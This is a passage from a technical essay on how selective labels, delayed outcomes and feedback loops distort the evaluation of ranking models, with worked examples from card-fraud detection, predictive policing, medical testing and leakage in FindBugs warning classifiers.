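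The correction fails if doctors chose patients for reasons that are not in the data. If they examined the test-negative patients who looked most unwell, 24% is too low. Without any assumption about the unexamined patients, the data are compatible with any figure from about 10% to 83%.

Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that one review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another found that researchers had failed to recognise it in 26% of 145 investigations.

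### Steady precision and falling recall

Suppose the running example is a shop that handles 100,000 purchases a day, 2,000 of them gift cards. The 100 frauds that staff miss each day are all gift-card purchases, which the ranker does not rank as risky. Criminals then start buying gift cards through hijacked customer accounts, and gift-card fraud rises from 100 to 1,100 purchases a day. Honest customers buy fewer gift cards, so total gift-card purchases stay at 2,000 a day.

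| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds found | 400 | 400 |
| Queue precision | 40% | 40% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 1,100 |
| Recall | 80% | 27% |

The shop can fill in only the first three rows from the queue's records, and those rows have not changed. A calibration check on reviewed purchases would also give the same result as before. The shop's main measure of its ranker has not changed even though fraud has tripled.

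Retraining on the queue's labels may not help. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out that a model trained on such labels estimates P(Y = 1 | X, reviewed), whereas the organisation needs P(Y = 1 | X). No gift card purchases were reviewed, so the new model has to extrapolate from other goods. It might still score gift cards highly, and staff would then discover the fraud, but nothing in the training data makes that particularly likely.

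The result also depends on how the shop treats unreviewed purchases. Suppose 20 gift-card purchases a day reach reviewers because other features raise their scores, and 11 of them are fraudulent. If those 20 are typical, a model trained only on reviewed purchases can learn that 55% of gift-card purchases are fraudulent, and the next queue will contain many more of them. But if the shop labels every unreviewed purchase as genuine, the model learns a rate of 11 in 2,000, or about 0.6%. More data labeled this way would make that estimate more stable without correcting it.

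De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the effect of selective labels on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. They wanted to predict whether the authorities would place the child outside the home within two years, but the data contained that outcome only for cases that call workers had passed on for investigation. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on investigated cases did badly on cases that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed. This weakness appeared only when the test set included dismissed cases as well as investigated ones.

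Their remedy is to treat a case as harmless if workers almost always dismiss cases like it. That is reasonable when the workers' agreement reflects expertise, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions to future work. In a ranked queue the remedy would be risky, because the ranker consistently passes over gift cards, and labelling them harmless would copy its mistake into the training data.

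### Runaway feedback

A ranker that learns from its own finds can also turn a small difference between classes into a very large one. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove this for software that sends police to the places where they have recorded the most crime. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

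Suppose that a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If a share x of the balls is red, the next ball added is red with probability

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When the red share x is 50%, a new ball has a 47.6% chance of being red, and when x is 47.6%, the chance is 45.2%. Whatever the mixture, a new ball is less likely to be red than a ball already in the urn, so the red share shrinks towards zero. In the long run the officer always goes to B, although B has only slightly more crime.

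When both areas have the same crime rate, the formula reduces to x, so nothing pulls the share towards one half. The share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the district with more crime, out of two, but the model ended up sending all of them there. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right shares.

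Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come from both areas wherever the officer is. If reports and the officer's own discoveries have equal weight, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives A a long-run share of 46.4% in the example above, close to its 47.6% share of crime. The error is larger when crime rates differ more or discoveries have more weight. The calculation also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. In triage, cardholders' disputes and users' complaints can weaken the loop in the same way, but it is also doubtful that they reflect true rates everywhere.

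Whether a review queue behaves like the urn depends on how it computes its track-record features. The urn counts finds without dividing by visits. A feature that counts past frauds in a class has the same flaw, since more reviews produce more finds. Dividing by the number of reviewed items largely removes the flaw, because doubling the reviews roughly doubles the finds and leaves the rate about the same. Dividing by all items in the class works only if outcomes also arrive for unreviewed items. Even a rate per review stops changing once staff stop reviewing the class, however much fraud it later contains.

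Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. It then keeps 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of what constant patrols would have found in A, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% in B, so the records are comparable. In the simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct shares. The correction can work only while both areas still receive some patrols.

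### When precision falls

A drop in precision is also ambiguous. Suppose the shop's staff now find 200 frauds a day instead of 400, while gift-card fraud has stayed at 100. Fraudsters of the known type may have given up because the shop kept catching them. Or they may have changed their purchases so that half score below the cut-off, which is decoupling.

| | Half the known fraud has stopped | Half the known fraud now evades the ranker |
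|---|---|---|
| Frauds found | 200 | 200 |
| Queue precision | 20% | 20% |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
| Recall | 67% | 40% |

The queue's records are identical in the two cases. Recall falls in both, even though in the deterrence case the shop has no more undetected fraud than before, so the number of missed frauds is more useful than recall. Later disputes from cardholders would help distinguish the cases, if cardholders notice most of the fraud.

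Drawing on experience at the travel site Booking.com, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) observe in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that fraudsters tend to make fewer of the attacks that fail and more of those that succeed. Fraudsters also occasionally retry old attacks to check whether the system still catches them, which is another reason to keep a feature with hardly any recent finds.

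### The limit of label-free monitoring

Because outcomes are scarce, many teams also use label-free monitors, which raise an alarm when the items or their scores start to look unusual. Such a monitor provably cannot detect a change that affects only which items are failures.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the features of a day's items, and let f be the ranker, so that the scores are f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ). A label-free monitor computes some statistic

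T = t(X₁, …, Xₙ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

and raises an alarm if T passes a limit. Now imagine two worlds in which the features have the same joint distribution and the only difference is which items are failures. The ranker computes the scores from the features, so T depends on the features alone and has the same distribution in both worlds. Therefore

P(alarm in world 1) = P(alarm in world 2)

If a team accepts false alarms on 5% of good days, the monitor will raise an alarm on only 5% of bad days. Collecting more items does not help, and neither does combining many monitors, because the combination is another statistic of the same kind. This applies to the gift-card fraud if the 2,000 daily purchases have the same features whether 100 or 1,100 of them are fraudulent.

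Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million loans. When he altered only the outcomes, none of his four label-free measures changed at all in any period. This was guaranteed because the measures are calculated without outcomes, so the result illustrates the proof but adds no independent evidence for it.

In practice, a wave of fraud will often change the inputs too, perhaps through odd purchase times or unusual amounts. A monitor can then detect a change, but working out how it affects the queue requires an assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if some assumption about the change also determines the new P(Y | X).

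Suppose that 10% of items are failures, and that a certain warning sign appears on 80% of failures and 10% of harmless items. The sign then appears on 17% of all items, and 47% of those are failures. Now suppose that one month the sign appears on 31% of items. If this is covariate shift, 47% of items with the sign are still failures, and about 16% of all items are now failures. If only the base rate has changed, failures must have risen to 30% of all items, and 77% of items with the sign are failures. The two explanations fit the unlabelled data equally well. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right under both kinds of change.

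### A chance of review for every item

By the same reasoning, the shop can learn nothing about the fraud rate for gift cards unless staff review some of them or the shop makes further assumptions. Without those reviews, its data consist of the features of all purchases and the verdicts on other goods, which have the same distribution whether none of the gift-card purchases are fraudulent or all of them are. Across the whole queue, 99,000 purchases a day go unreviewed, so the 400 known frauds are compatible with any recall from 0.4% to 100%.

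Now suppose that each item i has a known chance πᵢ of review, greater than zero, and that a lottery which ignores the outcome decides. Let Rᵢ = 1 if staff review the item and 0 otherwise, and let Yᵢ = 1 if it is a failure. An estimate of the total number of failures is

F = the sum of Rᵢ × Yᵢ ÷ πᵢ over all items

On average Rᵢ equals πᵢ, so each failure adds πᵢ ÷ πᵢ = 1 to the expected total, and each harmless item adds nothing. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the verdicts are correct.

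The shop could keep reviewing all of its top 1,000 purchases and give each of the others a 1% chance of review. This would add about 990 reviews a day. Staff would find an average of 11 of the 1,100 missed frauds, and each would count as 100 because it had a 1% chance of being reviewed. Adding the 400 frauds from the top of the queue gives a total of 1,500, and 400 out of 1,500 is the true recall of 27%. On a single day staff might find 7 or 15 instead of 11, so the shop would need to pool several days of results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports a similar weakness in medical corrections when there are few missed cases.

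Positivity is the requirement that every item has some chance of selection. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it rarely holds where people make the selection, because some cases look so clear that everyone decides them the same way. An analyst can try to estimate the chances from past decisions, but the estimate will be biased if reviewers acted on a predictor of the outcome that is missing from the data. Selecting items by lottery avoids both problems.

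Another policy is to review the items the model is least certain about. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies methods that favor uncertain posts when deciding what to send for review. These methods account for the benefit of judging the current post correctly, but not for the value of its label in later decisions. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a priority queue, limited to one post at a time, for posts whose labels would help the model most. This improves learning, but it does not give every post a known chance of review, so it cannot replace a lottery for counting missed failures.

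### Late, hidden and influenced outcomes

Even with a lottery, outcomes may arrive too late. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. If cardholders took 60 days to dispute the gift-card purchases, the shop would accept 66,000 fraudulent ones before the first dispute arrived. The queue itself can add to the delay. In Lykouris and Weng's model, sending more posts to reviewers lengthens the wait for every post's verdict, so labels arrive most slowly when suspicious posts surge.

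Late complaints are also a weaker standard than a reviewer's verdict. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an equivalent problem in medicine, where patients with a positive result get the better reference test and the rest get a different one. This makes the test being evaluated look more accurate than it is. If cardholders dispute only 300 of the 1,100 gift-card frauds, the shop will calculate a recall of 400 ÷ 700 = 57%, about twice the true figure.

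Sometimes the organisation's own action prevents an outcome. When a shop blocks a payment automatically, no chargeback can follow, and the shop never learns whether the customer was honest. Tax and colleagues say such payments cannot count as labelled. A rule that blocks many honest customers can therefore go uncorrected for a long time. The usual solution is a control group, a random share of payments that the system always approves, but this means knowingly letting some fraud through.

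Blocking hides the outcomes of the highest-scoring items, and a review cut-off hides those of low-scoring ones. Lykouris and Weng describe moderation systems that do both by removing posts above an upper threshold, keeping posts below a lower one, and sending only those in between to reviewers. The labels then come only from the middle of the range, so the platform has no verdicts on the posts its model is most confident about.

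Finally, seeing the score may influence the reviewer's verdict. Tax and colleagues list as an open question whether showing investigators an explanation of the model's prediction can bias their decisions. They add that some of the few relevant experiments used untrained online workers, who may behave differently from professional investigators. The size of any effect is therefore uncertain, but even a moderate one could hide decoupling. Suppose the queue's 1,000 items now contain 250 failures instead of 400, and reviewers who see the high scores wrongly confirm a fifth of the 750 harmless items. They record 250 + 150 = 400 failures, so measured precision stays at 40%. The next model then trains on 150 false verdicts a day. A random audit would repeat the error if auditors could see the scores, so they should judge the items without them.

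## Card-fraud data: how investigators' feedback shapes the model

Investigators' verdicts come from a biased sample of payments, but they are the most recent labels a fraud model can learn from. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, used archived data to test how much weight a model should give them. The data cover more than 75 million online purchases by European cardholders over two periods, 136 days from September 2013 to January 2014 and 296 days from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent.

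### Prompt labels and late ones

The fraud detection system in the study has the five layers of control described earlier: the terminal, blocking rules, scoring rules, a trained model and human investigators. Investigators write both kinds of rule, so they can add one when they notice a new fraud and delete one that raises too many false alarms. They cannot edit the trained model, which changes only when the company retrains it on new labels, usually at the end of the day. Tax and colleagues write that rules protect against a new attack until the model has learned it, but may stop working soon after investigators introduce them.

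In the experiments, a model trained on labels up to day t − 1 scores every payment on day t, and investigators check the 100 riskiest cards. They review all of a card's recent payments when they call its owner, so one alert can produce several labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues call these labels feedback.

The labels for nearly all other payments arrive late, because some cardholders rarely read their statements and the paperwork for a dispute takes time. If nobody has disputed a payment after a set period, such as a month, the company records it as genuine. The experiments simplify this by revealing every label after a fixed delay, seven days in the main tests. The 2014–2015 data contain about 185,000 payments a day, so at any moment the model has no labels for the last 1.3 million or so payments, except those on cards it sent to investigators.

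Queue precision can count payments or cards. With k for the number of cards checked, card precision is

CPₖ = fraudulent cards found ÷ k

A normalised version, NCPₖ, divides CPₖ by the highest value possible that day. If 50 cards are fraudulent and investigators find 40 of them in 100 checks, CPₖ is 0.4 and NCPₖ is 0.8. A company can calculate NCPₖ only after the late labels arrive and it knows how many cards were fraudulent, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend NCPₖ for tests on old data and CPₖ for daily use.

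They also removed the card number from the model's inputs, because the model could otherwise learn to recognise cards with earlier frauds and gain credit for catching the later ones. In practice, the company blocks a card as soon as it finds fraud on it, so there would be no later frauds to catch.

### A separate model for the verdicts

Feedback is recent but consists mostly of suspicious payments. The late labels cover all payments but may already be out of date. If a company pools the two, the late labels swamp the feedback. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one classifier, F, on feedback alone and another, D, on late labels alone, and combine their scores:

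score(x) = α × P_F(fraud | x) + (1 − α) × P_D(fraud | x)

They set α to 0.5. In the main test, F learns from the last 15 days of feedback, and D learns from eight days of complete labels that are at least a week old. Both are random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on all the frauds in its forest's training data and a random selection of genuine payments, because otherwise genuine payments would outnumber frauds by about 500 to 1.

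The table gives daily averages for 2014–2015. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment.

| Training labels | Fraudulent share of alerted payments | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and late labels, separate models | 77% | 37 | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32 | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week (ideal) | 63% | 30 | 0.96 |
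| Feedback and late labels, pooled | 61% | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25 | 0.94 |

Separate training found 37 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, compared with 25 for pooling. In the 2013 data, the figures were 35 and 22. The share of fraudulent payments is much higher than the share of fraudulent cards because thieves often use a stolen card several times, so the card figure is the better guide to what 100 phone calls achieve.

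Another version of the experiment nearly isolates the effect of the feedback model's weight. It averages the feedback model with eight others, each trained on one day of late labels. Investigators found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checks when all nine models had equal weight, and 39 when the feedback model had half the total weight. The two weightings also produced different alerts, so the models learned from somewhat different feedback.

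The feedback model even beat an ideal model trained on the true label of every payment from the past week, which no company could have. The feedback model's training data covered 15 days instead of seven, which may account for part of the difference. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of payment in the feedback. To rank the most suspicious cards correctly, a model has to distinguish frauds from genuine payments that look like frauds, and the false alarms investigators identify are examples of such payments.

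Over the whole day's payments, however, the feedback model was the worst of the five. It ranked a genuine payment above a fraudulent one in 13% of random pairs, compared with 4% for the ideal model. A model that learns only from its own queue can therefore order the top of that queue well but rank everything else poorly. Averaging it with the late-label model fixed most of this problem.

A standard correction for biased samples made matters worse. Importance weighting gives each training example the weight

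w = P(reviewed) ÷ P(reviewed | x, y)

so that payments with a small chance of review count for more. With these weights, the feedback model found 26 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in 2014–2015 instead of 32. Payments that look like fraud are also the most likely to receive a review, so the formula reduces the influence of the very examples that matter most at the top of the queue. The same method did work when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced the feedback with a random sample of payments above €500. The weighted model used a different type of random forest, though, so the weights may not explain the whole drop.

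Choosing a new α each day hardly helped, even with hindsight, and the best daily value averaged about 0.52. Having enough staff to check more cards helped more. With a 15-day delay in the 2013 data, the combined model's NCPₖ rose from 0.40 at 100 cards a day to 0.48 at 300. Recall can never exceed NCPₖ, so on an average day even 300 checks missed more than half of the fraudulent cards.

### How quickly the labels went out of date

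The ideal model and the late-label model both learned from about a week of complete labels, but the late-label model's labels were a week older. It found 25 fraudulent cards per 100 checks, compared with 30 for the ideal model. When the delay was 15 days and each model had 15 days of labels, the late-label model found 24 and the ideal model found 31.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also trained a model once and never updated it. With the 15-day delay, it found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checks in 2014–2015, against 24 for the late-label model that they retrained daily. In 2013 the figures were 20 and 24. (The paper's text describes the static model as the better of the two, but its table of results has it behind in both periods.)

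Going without retraining for most of ten months reduced the number of fraudulent cards found per 100 checks by about one, while a 15-day lag reduced it by seven. Short fraud campaigns would explain this, because a model two weeks behind would already have missed the current campaign, and another eight months would make little difference. Fresh labels may also help because frauds on the same stolen card tend to have similar features, even after researchers remove the card number.

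*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that 37.5% of successive frauds in the public, anonymised part of the 2013 card data are less than about a minute apart, which is some evidence that frauds come in short bursts. Bursts also make testing harder. If a researcher splits the data at random, frauds from the same burst can land in both the training and test sets, and the model will look better than it would on a future burst.

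Daily precision also depended heavily on how much fraud there was. All the models did best in February 2015, when the number of fraudulent cards was highest, and badly in October 2014, when it was lowest. A company that tracked only its queue precision might have mistaken February's higher precision for an improvement in its model.

To study sudden change, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined non-adjacent months into ten short streams, each with a known break in the middle. After the break, card precision fell by 7.7% for the combined model and by 12.5% for the late-label model. Part of each drop may be due to less fraud in the months after the break, but both models were tested on the same months, so the gap between them is good evidence that feedback helps a model adapt.

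### Spending reviews on less suspicious payments

Theory suggests that some reviews should go to items outside the top of the ranking. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubted that a real fraud team would agree to this, since investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested the idea on 12 million card payments from the payment company Worldline, covering 60 days. The two research teams shared members.

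Active learning means choosing which items to label according to how much their labels should improve the model. The baseline in this study was to review the 100 riskiest payments each day. The alternatives were to review the 95 riskiest and five others, chosen at random, for being unusual, or because the model was unsure about them.

None of these alternatives improved precision, and choosing the five at random or for being unusual made it significantly worse. This may be because lower-scoring cards were rarely fraudulent. Fraud was found in 62% of cards that scored above 0.99, but only 0.35% of those that scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% risk, because the model had learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. At that rate, reviewing five uncertain cards a day would uncover about one fraudulent card in 60 days. Reviewing five random cards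 a day would probably uncover none.

Carcillo and colleagues did improve precision without extra reviews. Each day they took 1,000 random unreviewed payments, labelled them genuine and added them to the training data. About two of the 1,000 would actually be fraudulent. This improved the precision of the top 100 payments by 5.84%, and a similar method improved card precision by 3.21%. The best number to add was about 2% of the day's payments. Adding fewer left too high a share of suspicious payments in the training data, and adding many more made frauds too small a share. Discarding some of the investigators' false alarms lowered precision, which supports the view that false alarms are valuable training examples.

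The method relies on fraud being rare among the transactions the model doesn't flag for review. In the earlier example, more than half of the unreviewed gift-card purchases were fraudulent, so the method would improve the ranking of familiar frauds but make the model more likely to miss gift-card fraud.

The test also put exploration at a disadvantage. Carcillo and colleagues judged each method by the frauds it found during the same 60 days, but the main benefit of random review is early warning of new types of fraud. The archive also lists undetected, unreported frauds as genuine payments, so a random review got no credit for selecting one. The results are convincing about the short-term loss from exploration, but they don't measure the value of discovering unknown fraud.

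A shop that blocks payments automatically can let some suspicious ones through to learn whether they are fraudulent. Tax and colleagues suggest favouring payments where the expected loss is small or the model is most uncertain, which should cost less than approving a uniform random share.

### Features that age at different speeds

A model can keep up with changes in fraud without retraining. If it has learned to rate any product with a high recent fraud rate as riskier, it can still detect fraud when fraudsters move from one product to the next, provided that the company keeps the rates up to date. Mao and colleagues designed their track-record features to work this way.

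They also used a feature called weight of evidence, which removes the overall level of fraud from a product's record:

WoE(product) = ln(product's share of all frauds ÷ product's share of all genuine purchases)

A product with 20% of the frauds and 5% of the genuine purchases has a weight of evidence of ln 4, or about 1.39. If fraud doubles across the shop, every product's fraud rate goes up, but its weight of evidence stays the same. The weight changes only when fraudsters or honest customers move between products. A team that tracks both the fraud rate and the weight can tell a general rise in fraud from an attack on one product.

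In Mao and colleagues' main test, which used a random split, the refreshed features reduced false alarms by about 20% for one business partner and 31% for the other at a fixed detection rate. The researchers also compared performance on purchases from inside and outside the training period, which is more relevant to ageing. The ordinary model did much worse outside the period, while the model with refreshed features declined much less. The data sets compared were similar but not identical, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. In one attack in April 2017, the refreshed model gave high scores to frauds that the ordinary model had missed, but a single chosen example cannot show how often that happens.

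The choice of feedback also affects these features. Mao and colleagues list automatic rejections as the fastest source of feedback, but warn that they are less reliable than reviewers' decisions or disputes. If a shop counted every rejection as fraud, a product with many rejections would get a high fraud rate, and the model would reject even more purchases of it.

Other features may age slowly because they are hard to change. In *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied insurance that covers buyers' return postage on the online marketplace Alibaba. Organised fraudsters obtained discounts from couriers and claimed the full price. Liang and colleagues argue that an account's claim count from last month is an unstable feature because fraudsters can easily change their tactics, whereas the links between people who work together are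 naturally stable.

Researchers built a network of about three million accounts and devices, linking each account to the devices it had logged in on. Fraudulent accounts clustered together. A neural network that used these links scored 0.623 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.547 for a model that used only the accounts' own features. In operation, the system flagged 44% more suspicious accounts than the old rules, with a precision of over 80%. An insurance specialist checked this precision each month on 300 random flagged accounts, a method that does not measure recall.

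The experiment shows that the links were useful, but not that they lose predictive power slowly, because Liang and colleagues used claims from a 30-day period and did not compare how the two kinds of feature performed months later. Their argument is consistent with the earlier point about the cost of evasion, since a gang can space out its claims for free but has to pay for more phones. The argument would be weaker if fraudsters found a cheap way to make one device look like many.

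A feature can also become less predictive because another model changes. Tax and colleagues give the example of a shop that checks for fraud both at login and at payment. When the shop improves the login model, different fraudsters reach the payment stage. Suppose that purchases from a new device used to be risky because thieves were logging in to stolen accounts. If the login model now stops most of those thieves, a new device will be a weak sign of risk at the payment stage, even though neither the thieves' methods nor the payment model has changed.

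### Old and new labels in bank transfers

The card studies leave open how a company should update its model when labels arrive late. It could update the model after every label, or wait for a full batch and train a new one. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on about 6.5 million bank records from September 2021 to August 2022. Each record was an account number a customer had just added as a transfer recipient. The model had to predict whether anyone would use that account for a fraudulent transfer within 30 days, which happened in fewer than one case in a thousand.

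Frauds usually came to light within a few days, and the bank labelled the other accounts genuine after 30 days. Immediate updating might therefore seem better, because the model could learn from September's frauds in September instead of waiting until early November for a complete monthly batch.

The table shows the average area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a random order would score about 0.1. The first model is an adaptive random forest, the best of those that update after every label. The other three use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence.

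| Model | February–April | June–August | January–August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated after every label | 16.6 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Trained once on three months, never updated | 23.9 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Retrained monthly on one month | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.2 |
| Retrained monthly on three months | 26.0 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

Immediate updating did worst. Amekoe and colleagues suggest that automatic drift handling can do harm when failures are very rare. The overall error rate depends almost entirely on legitimate transactions, so a detector that monitors it may discard the parts of a model that recognise an old type of fraud. In their tests, one simple decision tree scored 8.8 without such a detector and 2.0 with it.

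The model that the bank never updated narrowly beat the one it retrained monthly on a single month of data. But the static model had learned from three months of frauds, so this result doesn't show whether retraining helps. Compared with a retrained model that also used three months of data, the static model fell further behind over time, from 8% in February to April to 26% in June to August.

The old frauds still had some value. In March the static model beat even the one with three months of recent data, which Amekoe and colleagues take as a sign that earlier patterns had returned. With so few frauds to learn from, a bank may lose more by discarding older examples than it gains by focusing on recent ones. These results come from one bank over eight months, and the best number of months to keep will depend on how often a bank sees fraud.

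Immediate updating also saves computing power, which is why much of the research favours it. That saving matters less than it used to, because online shops can retrain their models from scratch every day, according to Tax and colleagues.

Newer papers have contributed more methods than fraud data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express, also starts from the problem of late labels. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework that accounts for fresh audit evidence and reviewers' workload, but uses no proprietary customer data. The payment results here therefore describe fairly old fraud: the purchases that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied are more than ten years old, and the bank's records end in August 2022. Lessons about card features also may not carry over to transfers, because a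 bank that assesses a new recipient has no purchase to compare with the customer's usual spending.

### What an archive cannot replay

An archive records only the frauds that somebody noticed. Suppose a new model picks 100 cards, of which 40 have recorded frauds and another 10 have frauds that the old system missed and the cardholders never noticed. Measured against the archive, the new model's precision is 40%, although investigators who called all 100 cardholders might have confirmed 50 frauds. This error is likely to favour models that resemble the old one, because investigators checked whatever the old system flagged, while a fraud that only the new model would have flagged is on record only if a cardholder disputed it. Carcillo and colleagues could not tell from their data whether a given fraud had been detected by the company's system or reported by a customer.

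An archive of authorised payments leaves out those that the blocking rules refused, and it includes frauds that a better model would have prevented. For example, if a new model had caught a stolen card on Monday, the company would have blocked it before the thief used it again on Tuesday, but Tuesday's fraud is still in the data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered deleting all later payments from a card after its first detected fraud, but decided against it because too few frauds would have remained.

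Fraudsters in archived data were responding to the system that was running at the time. Under a different model, they would have met different obstacles and might have chosen other products, amounts or cards. Tax and colleagues write that little is known about how fraudsters adapt, but note that they can influence a model's inputs only through what they do on the site. They suggest mapping the possible routes of attack in advance, as security engineers do with diagrams called attack trees.

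A replay can measure how well a model keeps up with changes that happened anyway, but not the changes the model would have caused. The rise from 25 to 37 fraudulent cards per 100 checks is therefore most believable as an estimate for the first days after a company switches models, before fraudsters have had time to react.

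## Tests on later or different data: software warnings, code changes and AI conversations

In fraud data, ordinary change is hard to separate from fraudsters' reactions to the ranker. The two are easier to separate in software archives, because programmers seldom have a reason to hide a bug from a bug-finding tool. If a ranker of code warnings does badly on later data, the likely causes are ordinary changes in the project or mistakes in the original test.

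### The Golden Features

A 2018 study compared 116 features that earlier work had proposed for separating useful FindBugs warnings from false alarms, and selected 23 that became known as the Golden Features. Their apparent success depended largely on leaked answers. Later studies that used them reported up to 98% precision, 96% recall and an AUC of 99.5%, where 50% is no better than chance. The choice of model made little difference, and some researchers concluded that the problem was inherently easy.

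Kang and colleagues first reproduced this result. The data contained 31,058 warnings from two snapshots of nine Java projects, one for training and a later one for testing. They then looked at which features the model relied on, using LIME, a tool that estimates how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. In all 50 predictions they sampled, the same two features were among the top three. Both were track records of the form

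context = (actionable warnings − false alarms) ÷ all warnings in the same file or package

The formula included the answer, from two years later, for the warning that the model had to predict. This part of the leak is worst in small groups. In a file with one warning, the context is +1 if that warning is actionable and −1 if it is a false alarm, so the feature is the answer. In a group of 100 warnings, each warning's own answer changes an actionable rate by less than one percentage point.

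Leaving out each warning's own answer would not have fixed the problem, because its neighbours' answers came from the future too. If programmers rewrite a file a year after the test date, all five of its warnings may disappear together, and the fate of four of them gives away the fifth. A model that used only the five leaking features did almost as well as one that used all 23. Its F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.88, where

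F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Kang and colleagues found the second mistake when they tried simpler models. One of these labels a warning using the k most similar warnings in the training data. It worked best at k = 1, with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for k = 10. This was surprising, because using only one neighbour is usually unreliable, as that neighbour may be atypical. The nearest neighbour was often the same warning, because any warning present in the code at both snapshots appeared in both the training and the test data, with the same label. Only 2,615 of the 15,695 test warnings were new.

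Even a simple lookup could exploit this, reaching an F1 of 0.75 by copying the label of a training warning with the same class name and bug pattern. A live system could not do the same, because those warnings are still open when it is trained and nobody knows yet whether developers will fix them.

| Version of the test | F1 | F1 if every warning counts as actionable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the earlier studies | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
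| Without the five leaking features | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Without those features or duplicates | 0.31 | 0.37 or 0.52 | 0.59 |
| No duplicates, track records rebuilt from past data | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

(The last row covers eight projects instead of nine. The paper gives two values for the baseline in the third row, and the higher one agrees better with its own list of how many warnings were actionable in each project. For the AUC in the last row, its text has 0.59 and its table 0.54.)

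The third column is the trivial baseline. If a share a of the warnings is actionable, calling all of them actionable gives a precision of a and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2a ÷ (1 + a)

This score rises with a, although the baseline has learned nothing. New warnings were more often actionable than old ones, so removing the duplicates raised the baseline score. The model's F1 is 0.38 in both the second and last rows, which is above the baseline in the second row but below it in the last.

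The AUC is the more useful comparison for triage, because a baseline that labels every warning actionable gives developers no order to work in. An AUC of 0.54 means an actionable warning ranks above a false alarm 54% of the time. The low AUC was not a result of decoupling, because the features had never been very informative.

When Kang and colleagues removed the duplicates but kept the leaking features, F1 rose slightly, to 0.90. A researcher who had checked only for duplicates could therefore have wrongly concluded that the result was sound.

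### Warnings that disappear without a fix

The labels were also doubtful. The studies took a warning's disappearance from the code as a sign that it was actionable. Disappearance is itself a proxy, because a warning can also disappear when programmers replace the code around it for another reason.

Kang and colleagues examined 1,357 warnings that had disappeared. They judged 49% to be actionable and 13% to be false alarms, and could not tell for the other 38%. In one undecided case, FindBugs had recommended a more efficient way to create a number object. Programmers later removed the line because they had changed what that part of the program did, so its removal doesn't show whether anyone cared about the warning.

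Warnings that remain in the code are also ambiguous. Some projects keep a filter file listing the warnings developers have dismissed. Across 11 such projects, the filter matched an average of 31% of open warnings (median 18%). Developers had probably never looked at many of the others, so counting those as false alarms has much the same problem as recording every unreviewed payment as genuine.

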